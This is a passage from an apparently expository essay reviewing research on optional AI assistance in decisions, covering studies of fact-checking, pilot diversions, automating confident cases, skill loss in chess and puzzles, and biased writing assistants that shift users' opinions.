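This arrangement had the highest accuracy in three of the four studies, although its one-point lead on the X-rays was not significant. But no doctors worked this way, and much of the accuracy comes from the second doctor. If a third doctor with 76 percent accuracy took the AI's place in the formula, the result would still be about 85 percent. The AI helps mainly by picking out the scans that need a second reading, about 32 in every 100. The method also fails when the doctors are inaccurate. On the electrocardiograms, the second doctor was right little more than half the time, so the combined accuracy was lower than the AI's alone.

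The first doctor's usual route is intact, but this is not a split interface either, because the doctor has no AI route.

### Holding on to a finished plan

People may resist the AI's answer because they have already put effort into their own. Reicherts and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked 21 people, nearly all of them experienced investors, to manage a pretend portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. The participants chose from 31 funds. They built a portfolio without AI and then revised it twice, using a different assistant each time.

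One assistant, RecommendAI, listed funds to buy or sell when the person pressed a button. The other, ExtendAI, asked the person to write down a plan and their reasons, then returned the text with comments in bold. RecommendAI is closer to a split interface because its advice stayed hidden until the person asked and the rest of the trading platform worked as before. But the study called for everyone to use RecommendAI, so it did not test whether people would choose to.

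ExtendAI's comments built on the person's own plan, so there was no separate analysis to reconcile with it. ExtendAI worked best for people who were still making up their minds. People who had already thought their plan through benefited less, sometimes because the plan was already good and sometimes because they were attached to it. One participant said that by that stage "you just want to believe in your belief".

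Neither tool led to clearly better portfolios. People held investments in three more countries on average after using ExtendAI, compared with 2.3 more after RecommendAI, but the results varied so much between people that this difference means little. Investments were also spread more evenly across countries after ExtendAI, and slightly more evenly across industries after RecommendAI. Reicherts and colleagues published only descriptive figures and did not test whether any of these differences could be due to chance.

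People spent an average of 17.5 minutes on the task with ExtendAI, including 8.4 minutes writing out their plan, compared with 8.6 minutes with RecommendAI. They also rated ExtendAI as somewhat more demanding. Even so, 10 people preferred ExtendAI and 11 preferred RecommendAI. Some found recommendations easier to act on, while others felt that getting a recommendation at the start took the decision away from them.

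About 23 percent of the trades people made with ExtendAI had not been in their written plan. RecommendAI had suggested 45 percent of the trades people made with it. People might have made some of those trades anyway, so RecommendAI did not necessarily have twice as much influence as ExtendAI.

How people felt before and after they saw their investments' performance is more informative. With RecommendAI, 86 percent were confident in their decision, but only 43 percent were satisfied with the outcome. With ExtendAI, both figures were 67 percent. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that writing the plan helped people better understand its risks. That is possible, but satisfaction also depended on price movements that the researchers invented.

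If advice helps most while a person's ideas are still forming, a split interface has an advantage over designs with a fixed order. A person can open the panel halfway through a case, when they have some thoughts of their own but no finished answer to defend. But people might instead open it straight away to save effort, or only at the end for reassurance.

### Evidence without a verdict

Reconciling is also easier if the AI gives people material to reach their own conclusions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by asking people to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. The researchers compared the judgements with labels from high-quality human raters.

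They built an AI fact-checker that broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and rated the sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common rating. They measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that rating. For example, if 45 of 50 valid runs rated a sentence accurate, the AI's rating was "accurate" with 90 percent confidence.

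The AI rated 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, and individual people without AI rated 75.1 percent correctly. But the AI did much worse when its confidence was low, so Jain and colleagues accepted its rating whenever its confidence was above 62 percent and gave people the other 280 sentences. The AI rated only 60.5 percent of those correctly.

The researchers then tested nine kinds of AI help on these difficult sentences, each with a separate group of about 70 people, and compared them with a group that had no AI help. Everyone could still check facts the usual way, by searching the web. But the AI help appeared automatically, on sentences the software had chosen, so the experiment tests what an AI route should contain, not the effect of being free to ignore it.

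| What people saw | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when the AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI help** | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| **Search results and selected quotations** | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| **The same, with the AI's reasoning and ratings** | 86% | Significantly worse than with no AI help |

Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The AI's reasoning and ratings helped even more when it was right but misled people when it was wrong, so the overall gain was not significant. Search results on their own made no difference, which suggests that the quotations helped because the AI had selected relevant passages. Showing people the AI's arguments for both possible ratings did not help either.

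This is a good reply to the reconciliation objection. People use a quotation to reach their own answer, so it doesn't compete with that answer. A quotation can also help when the AI's answer is wrong. Jain and colleagues point out that the AI may have found the right passage but misunderstood it, and the reader may still understand it correctly.

The most accurate method combined people's ratings with the AI's. For each difficult sentence, the researchers collected several ratings from people who saw the quotations and took the majority rating. They used the AI's own ratings for the rest. The combination was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone, or about 70 fewer mistakes. This is a rare case of complementarity on a realistic task where the AI was better than the average person.

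It is less certain how much of this was due to the quotations. The same procedure reached 89.3 percent with people who had no AI help, but those ratings came from an earlier round, and people in the later round could have had more practice. The researchers also picked the 62 percent cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, which slightly inflates both figures.

People became more accurate with practice. In a final round with the same pool of participants, those working without AI were right on 82.7 percent of all the sentences, up from 75.1 percent in the first round. Seeing quotations no longer made people significantly more accurate on the difficult sentences, and the full display, with reasoning, ratings and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate overall (p = .004).

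A panel of evidence may therefore be most useful to people new to a task. Skilled people lose little by leaving it closed, and they may be better off without a panel that shows verdicts. An optional panel would suit both groups if people can judge their own skill accurately.

### Two answers, or part of the question

Quotations suit fact-checking because a single passage often settles whether a claim is true. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for similar benefits in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which covered a wider range of questions, including science problems, long texts and conversations in which somebody might be lying. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and focused on the questions where it was least confident.

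One kind of help showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 low-confidence questions, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model's 37.7 percent. People improved by 17.4 percentage points when the model's preferred answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

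Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of overreliance, but the figures don't fully support that. People did not become less accurate when the model was wrong, though its help failed to lead them to the right answer. The researchers' closer reading of the responses is better evidence of overreliance. People tended to fix on the model's first suggestion even when the second was correct, and on tedious questions they used a suggestion to avoid checking for themselves.

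Two candidate answers are in some ways harder to use than one, because the person has to choose between them and may also have their own answer. Two candidates help most when they give the person something specific to check, such as one possible explanation to look for in a long text.

The other kind of help, subtask delegation, avoided competing answers by dividing the work. The model split each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered those on which its confidence was below 80 percent. The model then combined all the answers. This is completely different from the usual process, because people answer smaller questions that the model has chosen instead of the original one. The result is evidence about dividing work with an AI, and the method has little in common with a split interface.

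Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on questions that required searching for facts and by 25 points on questions about long texts, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from a small subset of the 122 questions, so a few answers could change it considerably.

The 25-point gain is also weak evidence about human ability. On the long texts, the software sent people only 0.5 percent of the smaller questions, so the model must have answered nearly all of them.

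Delegation made no difference on the tasks about deception because the model's smaller questions left deception out. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced questions about gardening but none about whether the other party was behaving suspiciously, so nobody considered that possibility. A person who keeps the original question in view, as in a split interface, at least has a chance to notice suspicious behavior.

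Giving people the questions they seemed likely to answer better than the model raised overall accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. The study was far too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, which left little room for improvement, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were.

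### Support that starts before the decision

Most of these participants were not experts in the task. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, worked with 32 professional pilots on diversions, in which the crew must choose another airport because the flight cannot reach its destination. Pilots prepare for diversions even when nothing is wrong, by keeping track of the weather and nearby airports. An AI can therefore help before a decision is needed, when neither the pilot nor the AI has a finished answer.

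Each pilot flew three scenarios in a simulator with one of four versions of a support system, and eight pilots used each version. All four versions had a map and a table of nearby airports, with details such as weather, runways and flying time.

- **The plain version** showed the table without AI, and only once an emergency had begun.
- **The recommendation version** also appeared in an emergency. It put the airports in order of suitability and marked up to three as recommended.
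- **The continuous version** was available throughout the flight. It highlighted possible problems at nearby airports in yellow or red and adjusted the highlights in an emergency, but never recommended an airport.
- **The combined version** gave continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The recommendation version is an overlay. The continuous version is like a split interface in an important way, because pilots could use it or ignore it while they flew as usual. But once they opened the table, they couldn't avoid the highlights, much like the magenta buttons in Word.

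In one scenario, a power cut had closed Hamburg airport, and the system recommended nearby Hanover. Other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there and fill it up, but the system did not account for traffic. Zhang and colleagues wanted to see whether the pilots would consider traffic themselves, even though Hanover looked like a sensible choice.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after an engine failure, compared with the plain version |
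|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 1 of 8 | Baseline |
| **Recommendations** | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds (p = .066) |
| **Continuous** | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds (p = .025) |
| **Combined** | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds (p = .006) |

Pilots with the plain table made the fewest mistakes. Only the recommendation version was significantly worse (p = .02), but with eight pilots per group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of the continuous or combined version. For the same reason, it does not establish that either was safer than recommendations alone.

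The pilots' comments help explain the errors. Two of the eight pilots who received recommendations thought of the traffic at Hanover, and both had set the recommendations aside to reason for themselves. In the continuous version, the system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots knew the wet runway was not a serious problem, but several found the colour hard to ignore and viewed Hanover more favourably.

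In the other two scenarios, nearly everyone chose the same airport whichever version they had, so the AI mainly affected speed. After an engine failure, all three AI versions seemed to save time, although the result for recommendations alone narrowly missed statistical significance. Recommendations showed no sign of being quicker than continuous support. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, but this difference also fell short of significance (p = .073). When Hamburg closed, the decision was not urgent, and decision times did not differ significantly.

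The explanation for the heart attack scenario fits the reconciliation objection well. Many pilots with the combined version had already decided during normal flight to go to Casablanca in an urgent case, so the system's recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw only the recommendation had to work out whether it made sense. The comparison leaves out preparation time, because timing started when the pilot opened the system or switched it to emergency mode, but the time after that point is what matters in an emergency.

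Agreement made this easy. The combined version has not resolved what to do when a prepared plan and a recommendation differ. Three of its eight users still chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

Gajos has described a study of paediatric trauma care in which information together with a recommendation worked best. Trauma teams and pilots in an emergency have little time to turn information into a decision, so a recommendation may help them more than it helps an officer who has an afternoon to read a housing claim.

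Thirty of the 32 pilots, though, said the system's greatest value was in bringing together information they normally have to collect from several places, which the plain version also did. Before adding an AI route, a designer should check how much they could gain by improving the usual one.

### Letting the AI decide the clear cases

In all these designs, a person has to combine the AI's contribution with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how well people do this and whether it would be better not to ask them to. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They had a link to a Google search and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

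The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80 percent of the statements rated 80 percent likely to be true were true. If the AI's estimate is x, "true" is the right answer with probability x and "false" with probability 1 − x. An AI that always picks the more likely answer is therefore right with probability max(x, 1 − x).

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate for every statement they judged. This let the researchers calculate V(x), the chance that a person is right after seeing an estimate of x. Their rule is then simple:

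**Let the AI decide if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x). Otherwise, ask a person.**

When the AI's estimate x is 0.5, the AI is guessing, while people were right 62 percent of the time, so a person should decide. When the estimates averaged 0.81, the AI would have been right 81 percent of the time by calling every statement true. People who saw such an estimate were right about 79 percent of the time, so they would have done better to follow it. The accuracy curves for people and the AI crossed at about 0.33 and 0.69, so under the rule, people decide on statements with estimates between those values and the rest are automated.

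In the second stage, the researchers tested the rule on new participants and compared it with other arrangements. (The figure for the AI alone is a calculation from its estimates.)

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| **People, without the AI's estimates** | 68.9% |
| **People, always shown the AI's estimate** | 72.3% |
| **The AI** | 73.3% |
| **The AI if confident, otherwise people without its estimate** | 74.7% |
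| **The AI if confident, otherwise people shown its estimate** | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases worked better than having people judge all of them with AI help. Once the AI had decided the clear cases, showing people its estimates for the rest added 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This makes sense, because an estimate near 50 percent barely favors either answer. The quotations in Jain and colleagues' study may have helped on uncertain cases because they contained facts that people could use even when the AI had no clear answer.

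Agarwal and colleagues also investigated why people did worse than the AI on its confident cases. This was partly because people made less effort, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was undecided. But the larger problem was overconfidence. Of the statements people rated as definitely false, 29 percent were true. According to the researchers' model, people gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but gave too much weight to what they had found themselves.

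The reconciliation problem arose here even though people saw the AI's estimate from the start, so it cannot be due only to attachment to a finished answer. To measure how much accuracy people lost, the researchers used a statistical formula to combine each person's judgement with the AI's estimate. The formula was right 75.3 percent of the time, about two percentage points more often than the people were. At least 7.7 percent of the people's mistakes therefore came from combining the information badly.

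The formula also did only slightly better than dividing the cases, at 75.3 percent compared with 74.9. On this task, a designer who can automate clear cases gains little by helping people reconcile their views with the AI's.

None of these arrangements was a split interface, because people could not choose whether to see an estimate. The results suggest that people with that choice would lose almost no accuracy by skipping the estimate when the AI is unsure, but would lose some by skipping it when the AI is confident. Even if they looked at a confident estimate, they would still lose some accuracy by trusting themselves too much. A split interface leaves the confident cases with the person, so it would be less accurate on them than automation.

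This argument depends on the AI's confidence reliably indicating its accuracy. It did for the Wikipedia statements, because the researchers had a large collection of checked answers they could use to adjust it. In Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Automating the confident cases there would have let many errors through unreviewed.

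In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still give people some of the statements to judge, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They did not run the experiment again, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. If the estimate is right, accuracy alone no longer justifies keeping people involved in this kind of fact-checking.

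## Who uses the AI route, and do they keep their own skill?

An optional AI can help only the people who look at it. The usage rates from the 2006 button task were averages, so they don't show that some people check an extra toolbar constantly while others go straight to the menus they know.

### Who takes the shortcut

Gajos and Chauncey studied these differences in *The Influence of Personality Traits and Cognitive Load* (2017), with 16,373 volunteers on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to see how they compare with others. The volunteers picked items from a multi-level menu that never changed. A separate toolbar held copies of up to six recently chosen items, and it included the item they needed about half the time.

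Gajos and Chauncey measured how often people used the shortcut when it was available. They divided the number of items a person clicked on the toolbar by the number of times the toolbar contained the right item. Someone who had 40 chances and used 30 of them scored 75 percent.

To test whether a second task interfered, the researchers had people memorise up to six letters and numbers before each round of 20 selections and recall them afterwards. They also gave short questionnaires on need for cognition and extraversion, and analysed the answers of 4,866 people.

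| | Useful shortcuts taken at the lowest level | Useful shortcuts taken at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| **Need for cognition** | 70.6% | 81.6% |
| **Extraversion** | 82.9% | 76.1% |
| **Symbols to memorise (none or six)** | 80.8% | 78.9% |

The second task lowered use of the toolbar by less than two percentage points. With so many participants, this difference is statistically significant, but it hardly matters in practice. Gajos and Chauncey conclude that a split interface should still help people who are busy with something demanding. That may be too optimistic for decisions, because remembering six symbols is not much like weighing up a diagnosis. The software had also prompted people to try the toolbar during practice if they had not already done so.

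Need for cognition made more difference, although the 70.6 percent figure comes from only 45 people. About 94 percent of participants were in the top three of the five groups, whose averages ranged from 73 to 82 percent. People who dislike thinking probably don't often volunteer for something advertised as a "Multitasking Test", so the study has the least data on the people most likely to ignore an optional AI.

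The researchers had not predicted whether extraverts would use the toolbar more or less. Earlier work had found that introverts do better at dull tasks and extraverts at more stimulating ones, so the result may apply only to tasks as dull as this one. Both links with personality remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and computer use.

### How a helpful design can widen a gap

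People have to check the toolbar and resist opening the menu out of habit. Those who enjoy mental effort may mind this less.

In the invented example used earlier, the usual route takes 6 seconds and the shortcut takes 2. If the toolbar has the right item half the time and we ignore the time spent looking at it, a person who takes 81.6 percent of the useful shortcuts saves an average of 1.63 seconds per selection. A person who takes 70.6 percent saves 1.41 seconds. Both are faster than before, but two people who used to be equally fast are now 0.22 seconds apart.

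A fifth of a second in a menu is unimportant, but the gap could matter more if the panel held a warning about a drug interaction and some doctors rarely opened it. Decisions show some sign of the same pattern, since people with a high need for cognition were also keener to request help with prescribing exercise. But using the AI more is an advantage only if its advice is good. People were better off ignoring it on the film questions, where it was nearly always wrong.

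Need for cognition does not predict everything people do with an AI. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. Each person decided eight practice cases with feedback and then eight more without it. One group had no AI, while the others saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy, usually with an explanation.

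People with a high need for cognition were not significantly more accurate than people with a low one (p = .78), and the two groups found the task about equally difficult. The published margin of error makes an accuracy gap of more than about six percentage points unlikely.

This result is compatible with the toolbar study because the two studies measured different things. The toolbar study measured whether people accepted an offer of AI help. In the loan study, the AI's prediction was on the screen from the start, and the study measured how well people decided after seeing it.

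Cau and Spano discuss two experiments on music recommendations by Millecamp and colleagues that fit this distinction. When people had to open the explanations themselves, explanations raised the confidence of those with a low need for cognition and lowered it for those with a high one. When the explanations were always visible, need for cognition made no difference to how people perceived them. However, Cau and Spano's own earlier study of job applications offered explanations on request, and the trait made no difference there either. They also suggest that the loan task, with eleven facts about each applicant, may have been so hard that enjoying thinking helped little.

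### When the AI is harder to reach

It takes effort to notice an optional AI and to get to it. The forecasting game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* varied the effort of getting to it by making people type a code before they could see a personal AI's advice. The September 2026 version of the paper reports results from 69 people, who played the game as part of a university course.

| Code to type | Time limit | Rounds in which people tried | Rounds in which they got the advice |
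|---|---|---|---|
| **4 characters** | 10 seconds | 53.6% | 50.7% |
| **10 characters** | 10 seconds | 42.8% | 29.7% |
| **10 characters** | 8 seconds | 42.0% | 19.6% |

Longer codes seem to have discouraged some people, but much of the fall in use came from people who wanted the advice and failed to get it. With the shortest time limit, 31 of 58 attempts failed. Someone looking only at a record of who saw the AI's advice would mistakenly count those people as having chosen not to use it.

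The experiment cannot show how much the codes themselves mattered, because everyone was given them in the same order, from shortest to longest, and the forecasting tasks changed too. People may have grown tired, or decided after seeing the outcomes that the advice was not worth the trouble. They also had advice from another AI on the screen throughout, which gave them less reason to want a second opinion.

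The differences between people are more striking. Twenty of the 69 did not get the advice in any of the ten rounds that required a code, and three got it in all ten. In the two rounds with four-character codes, 28 people got no advice, 12 got it once and 29 got it both times. If everyone had been equally likely to get it in each round, about 34 people would have got it exactly once. Most people apparently had a consistent preference for or against getting the advice, so the average rate of about 50 percent describes few of them.

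A price can have a similar effect to a code. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people logic puzzles in which they had to order six objects using five clues. In two of the three groups, people could click a button to learn the position of one randomly chosen object. Each click cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points, and a solved puzzle earned one point. The difference in price was just over a cent per click.

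People clicked the button 6.67 times on average at the lower price and 3.33 times at the higher one. Wu and colleagues call this difference significant, but they used a looser standard than usual (p < .10, counting only differences in the expected direction), so the evidence is suggestive at best. Of the 82 people who had the button, 33 never used it.

### Learning what the software can do

People who often take the AI route may learn less about the rest of the interface. In a study of 36 people using menus on small and large screens, Findlater and McGrenere (2008) found that people were faster with accurate adaptive menus than with less accurate ones, but less aware of the full set of items. Findlater and Gajos add that in a follow-up study, people who had used highly accurate menus did worse on new tasks.

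These split menus still contained the unused items. But people who keep finding what they need at the top have little reason to read further down, whereas someone searching a whole menu for one command sees the names of many others.

More accurate predictions save people time and encourage them to use the shortcuts, but also leave them less prepared for tasks the software does not predict. Findlater and Gajos suggest that this lack of preparation matters most in complicated software that people are supposed to master over years, and less in programs they use occasionally.

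### Learning from the AI's help

Knowing where a command is differs from knowing how to make a decision. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn about nutrition while an AI helps them. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a certain nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat.

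Every fact came up in three questions. The first measured what the person already knew, the second came with some kind of help, and the third showed whether they had learned anything. The score for learning was the share of the possible improvement that a person made. Someone who went from 50 percent correct to 75 percent had closed half the distance to a perfect result and scored 0.5. (If people got worse, the score was negative.)

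Three experiments each tested a different kind of AI help. Participants in each also answered some questions without AI. On some of those they learned only whether they were right, and on others they also got an explanation.

| AI help | Learning with the AI | Learning when told only "right" or "wrong" | Learning when told "right" or "wrong" with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer and explanation (251 people)** | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
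| **Own answer first, then the AI's answer and explanation (268 people)** | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| **Explanation only (221 people)** | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's choices at the time. But people learned no more from seeing the AI's answer than from being told whether they were right. They learned significantly more from seeing only the explanation, and Gajos and Mamykina replicated this result with 270 new participants. They think people learned more from the explanation alone because they had to work out which meal it favoured instead of just taking the AI's answer.

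The people in the second row answered every question themselves before they saw the AI's answer and still learned nothing measurable from it, so practice alone may not preserve skill. They did learn from the same explanations when these came as feedback on whether their answer was right. One possible reason is that people pay more attention to a correction than to a suggestion that might be wrong. An officer who opens the AI panel after deciding a claim is in the same position as the people in the second row, because she can't be certain from the panel whether she was right.

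People with a high need for cognition also learned more from explanations alone. In the original experiment and the repeat combined, they scored 0.39 for learning, compared with 0.26 for people with a low need for cognition (p = .02). So a design can also widen a gap when everyone sees the explanation, because some people learn more from it.

The AI in these experiments was always right, participants could not choose whether to see its help, and each session took about six minutes. The results are a reason to put explanations rather than answers in an optional panel, but they do not show that people would open it or remember what they read a month later.

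### Practice only counts if people do it

Unlike full automation, a split interface leaves people free to practise. But the usual route preserves their skill only if they keep using it, and which cases they use it for matters as much as how many.

Suppose a housing officer decides 20 claims a week, 15 easy and 5 hard, and opens the AI panel for 4 of the hard ones. She still decides 80 percent of her claims alone, but only one of those is hard. Since people seem to ask for help mostly when they are unsure, they may give up the practice that would teach them most.

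In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people solved puzzles without AI for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without the help button, and then without AI again. All three groups got faster, but the group with cheap help seems to have improved least. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.32, compared with 1.66 for the group with expensive help and 1.95 for the group with none.

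The difference between cheap help and no help was again significant only under the looser test. The final solving times give clearer evidence. People took 112 seconds per puzzle after cheap help, compared with 87 after expensive help and 92 after no AI help. The three groups were about equally accurate by then.

When people asked for help may have mattered more than how often they asked. Wu and colleagues found that people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved more, while the number of requests had no apparent connection with improvement. The researchers did not assign how long people worked alone, so people who were keener or quicker to learn may simply have waited longer before asking.

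### Twelve weeks of chess

The best long-term evidence comes from a chess experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) describes the participants as 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year, about half of them 18 or younger. They played training games against a computer for 12 weeks.

According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone got automatic alerts when a position contained an especially good move. The alerts did not reveal the move, but the software explained it afterwards if the player missed it. The only difference between the groups was that one, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

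Adding the button comes close to adding an AI route to an unchanged task, because players could ignore it and find their own moves, just as players without it did. Yet Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players with the button improved by 30 percent, compared with 64 percent for those without it.

Players with the button asked for about 5 moves per game in the first week and 11 by the last. They did better in the training games, at least at first, but worse when they played without help. The harm came from requests on positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Asking about very easy or far too hard positions made little difference.

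They also played 24 percent fewer training games, and many said that using the button made the games less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would have reduced the gain from 64 percent to about 49 percent. Less practice may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

The players knew they were overusing the button. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* quotes one who said it "won't win me games against humans later on." The gap remained in tests several weeks after training ended. Strong players were as vulnerable as weak ones, but players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less.

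Both groups had the automatic alerts, so the experiment does not compare AI with no AI. In both this experiment and the puzzle experiment, participants were still learning, and both groups improved. The experiments are therefore evidence that an optional AI can slow learning, not that it makes experienced professionals lose skills they already have. The chess players had also signed up to improve, whereas people at work may accept slower learning to finish sooner.

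### How much a loss of skill would matter

How much a loss of skill matters depends partly on how good the AI is. In the earlier formula, accuracy when someone consults an AI is a + (1 − a) × d × h, where a is the AI's accuracy, d is the share of its errors the person catches, and h is the person's own accuracy. If a is 90 percent and d is 50 percent, a fall in h from 70 to 50 percent lowers accuracy when they consult the AI only from 93.5 to 92.5 percent. This assumes that a less skilled person still catches as many errors, which is doubtful.

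However, their accuracy falls by the full 20 points on the cases they decide alone. A split interface is more exposed to this loss than a recommendation overlay, because it relies on people to decide some cases without the AI. If their skill declines, the usual route becomes less useful even though the interface is the same.

Designers can try to keep users practicing by making the AI's answer harder to get. Knowledge at Wharton suggests a 30-second wait before a hint, or a limit on requests. The chess experiment tested neither, and both would hinder people who have a good reason to ask. Either measure might also deter mainly those who dislike effort, and so widen the gap in who benefits.

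An office might avoid some of this conflict by designing its automatic warnings like the chess alerts. Those alerts appeared automatically, so players did not have to remember to look for them, but players still had to find the move. A warning could similarly mark a claim as worth a second look without telling the officer what is wrong.

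## Can an optional AI steer people who are free to ignore it?

In the timed toolbar experiments, participants knew which button they had to click, so a shortcut could change only how quickly they reached it. Gajos says in the Motorola Solutions podcast that he and his colleagues had thought of split interfaces purely as a way to save effort. Then a psychologist suggested that making something easier to use might also affect whether people choose it.

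An optional AI is most likely to steer people when they work out what they want as they go. A writer plans only a few words ahead, so a phrase that appears on the screen can become part of the plan.

A person is formally free to ignore an AI if the software lets them finish the task without it. To be free in practice, they must also be able to ignore it without getting into trouble at work, and its offer must not sway them after they think they have set it aside.

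### Restaurant reviews

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, tested the psychologist's idea with a phone keyboard that had three suggestions above the letters. Each suggestion showed a word and the phrase that might follow it, and tapping it repeatedly inserted the phrase word by word. This is close to a split interface, because every letter stayed in its usual place and the suggestions had their own area, although they were always visible.

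The 38 participants each listed two good and two bad restaurant experiences and gave them star ratings. They then wrote four reviews, two with suggestions that leaned positive and two with suggestions that leaned negative. The researchers called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants would see them as a way to save time, not as hints about what to write.

Both versions used the same language model. It produced up to 400 candidate phrases, and a second program favoured the more positive or more negative ones, as long as they were reasonably likely to fit the sentence.

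Other people then scored each sentence of the 152 reviews from 0 (no positive content) to 2 (clearly positive). Reviews written with the positive suggestions averaged 1.22, versus 0.98 for the others (p = .0007). This difference was about three-quarters of that associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating. The amount of negative content did not differ significantly, perhaps because the "negative" suggestions were only less positive than the positive ones.

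Gajos describes the experiment differently in the podcast. He recalls that readers guessed the star ratings from the text and that their guesses differed by about half a star. But neither the 2018 paper nor Arnold's (2020) dissertation, which also describes the experiment, includes such guesses, so the scores for positive content are the better evidence.

The suggestions had a clearer effect on what people wrote than on what they thought. When participants rated the restaurants again after writing, their ratings had risen by 0.27 stars with the positive suggestions and 0.1 stars with the negative ones, which was not a significant difference. The experiment also had no group without suggestions, so we can't tell from it how much either version changed what people would have written alone.

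A keyboard's suggestions may be biased even if nobody intends them to be. Arnold and his colleagues trained their model on equal numbers of reviews with each star rating, then compared its unaltered suggestions with what reviewers had written. At the start of a sentence, people judged the suggestion more positive in 164 of 263 comparisons.

### Language models that take a side

Later experiments used language models that could generate arguments for a position. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes a study in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant was biased towards one side were twice as likely to write in agreement with it, and their opinions shifted the same way. Most did not notice the bias.

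In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by analysing 1,291 writing sessions on the same question and interviewing 19 other people while replaying what each had just written. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, the assistant suggested a continuation at the cursor, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore.

Writers often read a suggestion before they had worked out their own next point. They then considered whether they agreed and, if so, added examples from their own lives. A suggestion could set the topic even when writers rejected it, because some went on to argue against it. One participant denied having been influenced "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". But writers could choose only from the ideas they saw, many of which came from the assistant.

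The essays show the same influence. People with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Bhat and colleagues also found that essays tended to cover the topics people had seen in suggestions, even after accounting for the text they accepted. This link is weaker evidence of influence than the difference between the two groups, because the assistant based its suggestions partly on what the writer had already typed.

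The assistant did not save much time either. On average, people took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only 7.5 percent sooner. Bhat and colleagues estimate that people spent at least 37 seconds of a four-minute task evaluating suggestions.

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, which also found that people's opinions shifted (abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*). People who wrote with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*.

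The shift also appeared among people who saw the suggestions but used none of them. Because that was their own choice, they may have differed from the rest. But they probably disagreed with the assistant more to begin with, which would make a shift towards its position harder to find.

Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions.

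People do not absorb every bias, though. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes the evidence that AI passes bias to its co-writers as mixed. In one experiment it cites, by Baumler and Daumé, people's stories remained stereotyped even when the AI suggested words that contradicted the stereotypes. Those suggestions were single words, which may have less influence than phrases. In earlier work for his dissertation, Arnold found that people accepted more suggestions when they could see whole phrases.

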